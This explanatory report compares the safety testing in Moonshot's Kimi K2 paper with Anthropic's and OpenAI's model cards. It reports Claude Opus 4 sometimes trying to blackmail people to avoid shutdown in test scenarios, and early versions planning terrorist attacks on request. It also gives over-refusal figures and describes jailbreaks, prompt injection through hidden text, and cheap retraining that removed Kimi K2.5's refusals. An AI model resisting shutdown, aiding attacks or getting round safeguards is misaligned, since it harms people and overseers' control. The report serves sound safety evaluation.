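An inexpensive test with a public tool covers many kinds of harm, a developer can repeat it after each round of training, and outsiders can run something similar without the developer's permission. Promptfoo is also a mainstream choice, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to it for open-source testing. A few dozen cases per group may be enough for a first look at where a model is weak.

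A large difference can remain meaningful despite many grading errors. For chance to easily explain Kimi K2's lead over DeepSeek-V3 in Criminal under Iterative Jailbreak, the graders would have to have wrongly favoured Kimi K2 in about 14 of the 66 cases. That is possible with a poor automatic grader but less likely after human review.

In the Criminal category, all four models passed at least 95% of plain requests but no more than 58% under Iterative Jailbreak. Sampling error can't account for a fall that large in every model. False alarms over repeated attempts might explain part of it. A developer could find out how much by reading the failed cases, since Kimi K2 had only 28.

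## How does its scope compare with Western system cards?

Moonshot's test measured only how a chat model answers forbidden requests. Better grading and larger samples would have made it more precise without widening its scope. By then, some American developers were reporting several other kinds of test in their system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published in May with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, runs to more than 120 pages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) followed in August and runs to just over 30. It is the closer match for Kimi K2 because the gpt-oss models also have open weights. OpenAI called it a model card because other people would build the systems around the models.

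| Subject | *Kimi K2* | Anthropic, Claude 4 | OpenAI, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak resistance | Yes, including adaptive attacks | Yes | Yes, known jailbreaks |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No | Weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, AI research |
| Agent and tool-use tests | No, apparently run without tools | Hidden instructions, malicious computer use and coding | Only within the capability tests |
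| Deception and other misaligned behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal of harmless requests | No | Yes | No |
| Outside testers | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards around the model | None described | Detection systems, monitoring, account bans | Left largely to whoever runs the model |
| Retraining that removes safeguards | No | Tests on internal versions without safety training | Yes, simulating an attacker |
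| Threshold tied to the release decision | None | AI Safety Levels | "High" capability |

The first column may leave out tests that Moonshot ran but didn't publish, since *Kimi K2* is a research paper, mostly about training methods, with a safety section near the end. The gpt-oss column also has gaps, so they aren't unique to Moonshot or to Chinese developers.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Moonshot's work compares best in the first two rows. Anthropic tested each model on tens of thousands of plain harmful requests in several languages, and Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless answer to 98.43% of them (±0.30 points). On OpenAI's standard set, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored at least 96.7% in every category. OpenAI warns that this set no longer shows progress because its recent models do so well on it, and the company added a harder set built from realistic, mostly multi-turn conversations.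 On the harder set, gpt-oss-120b scored only 69.2% for requests about non-violent crime. Kimi K2's near-perfect rates on plain requests in four of the five harm groups may also reflect an easy test.

To test jailbreaks, OpenAI inserted known attack templates into its prompts, and gpt-oss-120b resisted at least 97.9% in each category. Unlike Crescendo, this test does not adapt to the model's answers. Anthropic used a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, with a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 without safety training as the attacker. At least one jailbreak worked on 18.21% of prompts against Opus 4 in its standard mode, and on 2.24% when the model reasoned at length first. Anthropic also tested thousands of long conversations, but gives no figures for them and says only that the results were similar to its previous model's. Moonshot's jailbreak test was therefore more demanding than OpenAI's in one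 respect, and its multi-turn results are easier to inspect than Anthropic's.

These figures are not directly comparable with Moonshot's. About 8% of Iterative Jailbreak attacks in the Harmful group succeeded against Kimi K2, which is less than 18.21%, but the prompts, attackers, graders and number of attempts all differed. Ranking the models would require a common test, and Moonshot ran its common test only on open-weight models. It did have access to Western models, since it queried four through their developers' official services for its capability tests.

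*Kimi K2* doesn't explain why hosted models were left out of the safety test, but there could be good reasons. If the hosted services added filters, Moonshot would have been comparing models alone with models plus filters. Cost may have mattered too, since Moonshot left Claude Opus 4 out of one coding benchmark because it was too expensive. Still, Moonshot published named rivals' results on refusals and jailbreaks, including many that were better than its own. In the equivalent tests, Anthropic compared Claude only with earlier Claude models, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with other OpenAI models.

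### Willingness and ability

Moonshot's plugin for chemical and biological weapons checks whether the model will answer, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the answer would help someone who got it. A model that knows little virology can fail the first kind of test by giving confident but useless answers, and an expert model that always refuses can pass it yet become dangerous once someone finds a working jailbreak. Testers therefore often train or keep a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with almost anything, and compare its answers with those of human experts.

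Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show why it matters to test capability as well as refusals. Sonnet 4 gave harmless answers to 98.99% of harmful requests, about half a point more than Opus 4, which is too small a gap to justify treating the two models differently. But because of its capability tests, Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards and security measures than the Level 2 it used for Sonnet 4. According to a summary of the weapons section, Anthropic ran trials of how much the models help people acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe them, and tested them on long virology tasks. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave help at the level that requires the stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

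The two kinds of measurement can also affect each other. Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than its predecessor, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the model's greater ability in biology. A vague reply from a weaker model may pass a safety test that a competent reply to the same prompt would fail.

OpenAI compared its models with scientists on several tests. In one, each of 108 questions described a common laboratory procedure with a serious error in it, and the model had to say how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42%, and every model scored lower. On a newer set based on 52 unpublished procedures, the models all scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, they all beat the equivalent expert score of 63%. These results are hard to combine into a verdict, but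 the human scores make them easier to interpret than a passing rate of 56% in the Criminal group, which has no human score beside it.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 while OpenAI was still evaluating gpt-oss, and OpenAI added it to the biology comparison along with Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. One set of questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and Kimi K2, like the other models, seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five. OpenAI concluded that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were competitive in biology with a version of gpt-oss-120b that it had retrained to be more dangerous. Kimi K2 answered those questions without web browsing or any such retraining, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with it.

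OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was arguing that gpt-oss would not advance the biological capabilities of open models, since existing ones already came close. Before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found the retrained gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model for the comparison. OpenAI's argument therefore depended on the two newer models. This kind of argument creates an awkward incentive, because every open release raises the baseline for the next one. A developer that publishes weights without measuring their dangers can make a later release look harmless by comparison.

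### Agents and misaligned behaviour

Leaving out agent tests is harder to excuse for Kimi K2 than for an ordinary chat model. *Kimi K2* reports that the model scored 65.8 on a simulated telecom support task that requires tools, compared with 57.0 for Claude Opus 4. Moonshot was thus claiming to match or beat a leading Western model at some of the work that carries these risks.

Anthropic tested its models as agents on about 600 scenarios in which a pop-up, hidden text or something similar is meant to divert the model from the user's instructions. Opus 4 withstood 71% of these attacks on its own and 89% with added safeguards. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, withstood 74% and 88%, so the more capable model was not more resistant without safeguards. Moonshot's "Prompt Injection" rates measure resistance to old jailbreak templates and can't be compared with these. Anthropic also gave its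 models 150 clearly prohibited coding tasks and 100 borderline ones, half of them harmless, with the same tools it used to measure coding ability. Opus 4 averaged 88% for safe behaviour before Anthropic added safeguards. Moonshot's remark that tool-related plugins suit agents better than "base LLMs" refers to this kind of test.

OpenAI did less here. It tested in chat whether a user could override a developer's standing instructions, but it didn't test instructions hidden in web pages or files. The gpt-oss-120b model resisted one override attack 78% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI acknowledges the shortfall and warns that developers may be less able to use standing instructions to prevent jailbreaks.

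Only Anthropic looked systematically for deception, hidden goals and sabotage. In these cases the model itself misbehaves, whereas most of Moonshot's prompts assume a malicious user. In contrived, extreme scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic found such behaviour rare and hard to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. During the assessment, Anthropic also found that early versions of Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt asked them to, and its fixes included restoring a safety-relevant dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Moonshot's nearest equivalent is the Excessive Agency plugin, which has a handful of prompts.

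Anthropic was also the only one to measure refusals of harmless requests. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of them, including questions like how to store ammunition at home. The other two documents give no such figure, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from excessive caution.

### What open weights change

After Opus 4 handled some biology prompts badly, Anthropic repeated them with the Level 3 safeguards switched on, and the system blocked every harmful answer. The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer of open weights has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI says attackers could retrain such a model to get past its refusals, and the developer could not add protections afterwards or revoke access.

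The safety test covers neither Kimi-K2-Base nor retrained versions of Kimi K2. Moonshot plainly expected people to retrain the model, since *Kimi K2* recommends an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters) for doing so. Kimi-K2-Base has no trained refusals for retraining to remove.

OpenAI did test what an attacker could achieve by retraining its model, assuming one with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget. Its researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained one version further on biology, with web browsing and data from human experts, and another on cybersecurity exercises. Neither reached the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. The cyber version came within three percentage points of OpenAI's o3 on one set of hacking challenges.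 In five simulated networks, no model completed any scenario, even with hints, which is reassuring about 2025 models but gives little indication of which was the most dangerous.

OpenAI also filtered the training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the paper on the retraining experiment, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Retraining can remove an open model's refusals, but an attacker who wants knowledge that was filtered out has to find it and teach it to the model. Moonshot describes checks on the quality and correctness of Kimi K2's training data but mentions no filter for hazardous knowledge. However, it refers readers to its report on an earlier model, Kimi K1.5, for most of the data processing.

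Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's experiment before the release. The AI evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One proposal it declined was to use a stronger method of drawing out the model's abilities across all the tests, which might have raised some scores. METR (2025) describes its review as intentionally narrow in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. This review was weaker than independent testing, but *Kimi K2* reports no outside scrutiny of its safety test.

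An experiment on OpenAI's scale is expensive, so it would be unfair to expect one from every developer. A smaller version would measure only how many refusals survive cheap retraining. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and several universities have since done this with a successor, Kimi K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5*, an automated summary of their study, a red-teamer cut refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, leaving core capabilities intact.

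### Who decides, and by what line

Anthropic tested several versions of each model during training. One internal team wrote a capability report covering all the scores, and another criticised it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then chose the model's safety level, based on the abilities of the release candidates and the trends during training. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the retraining results. Both companies set their own thresholds and judged whether their models crossed them, and both had a commercial interest in the result. But they publicly committed to those thresholds, so readers can check the reported scores against them and object. Moonshot set no threshold, so far worse safety results for Kimi K2 would not have contradicted anything in its technical report.

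### Moonshot's later models

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on its much larger model of July 2026, lists evaluations of coding, agentic work, knowledge, reasoning and vision. It compares the model with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and doesn't mention safety. This is weak evidence that the full report omits safety, since the abstract of *Kimi K2* doesn't mention its safety test either.

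The British and American government AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in the same month. They found that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).
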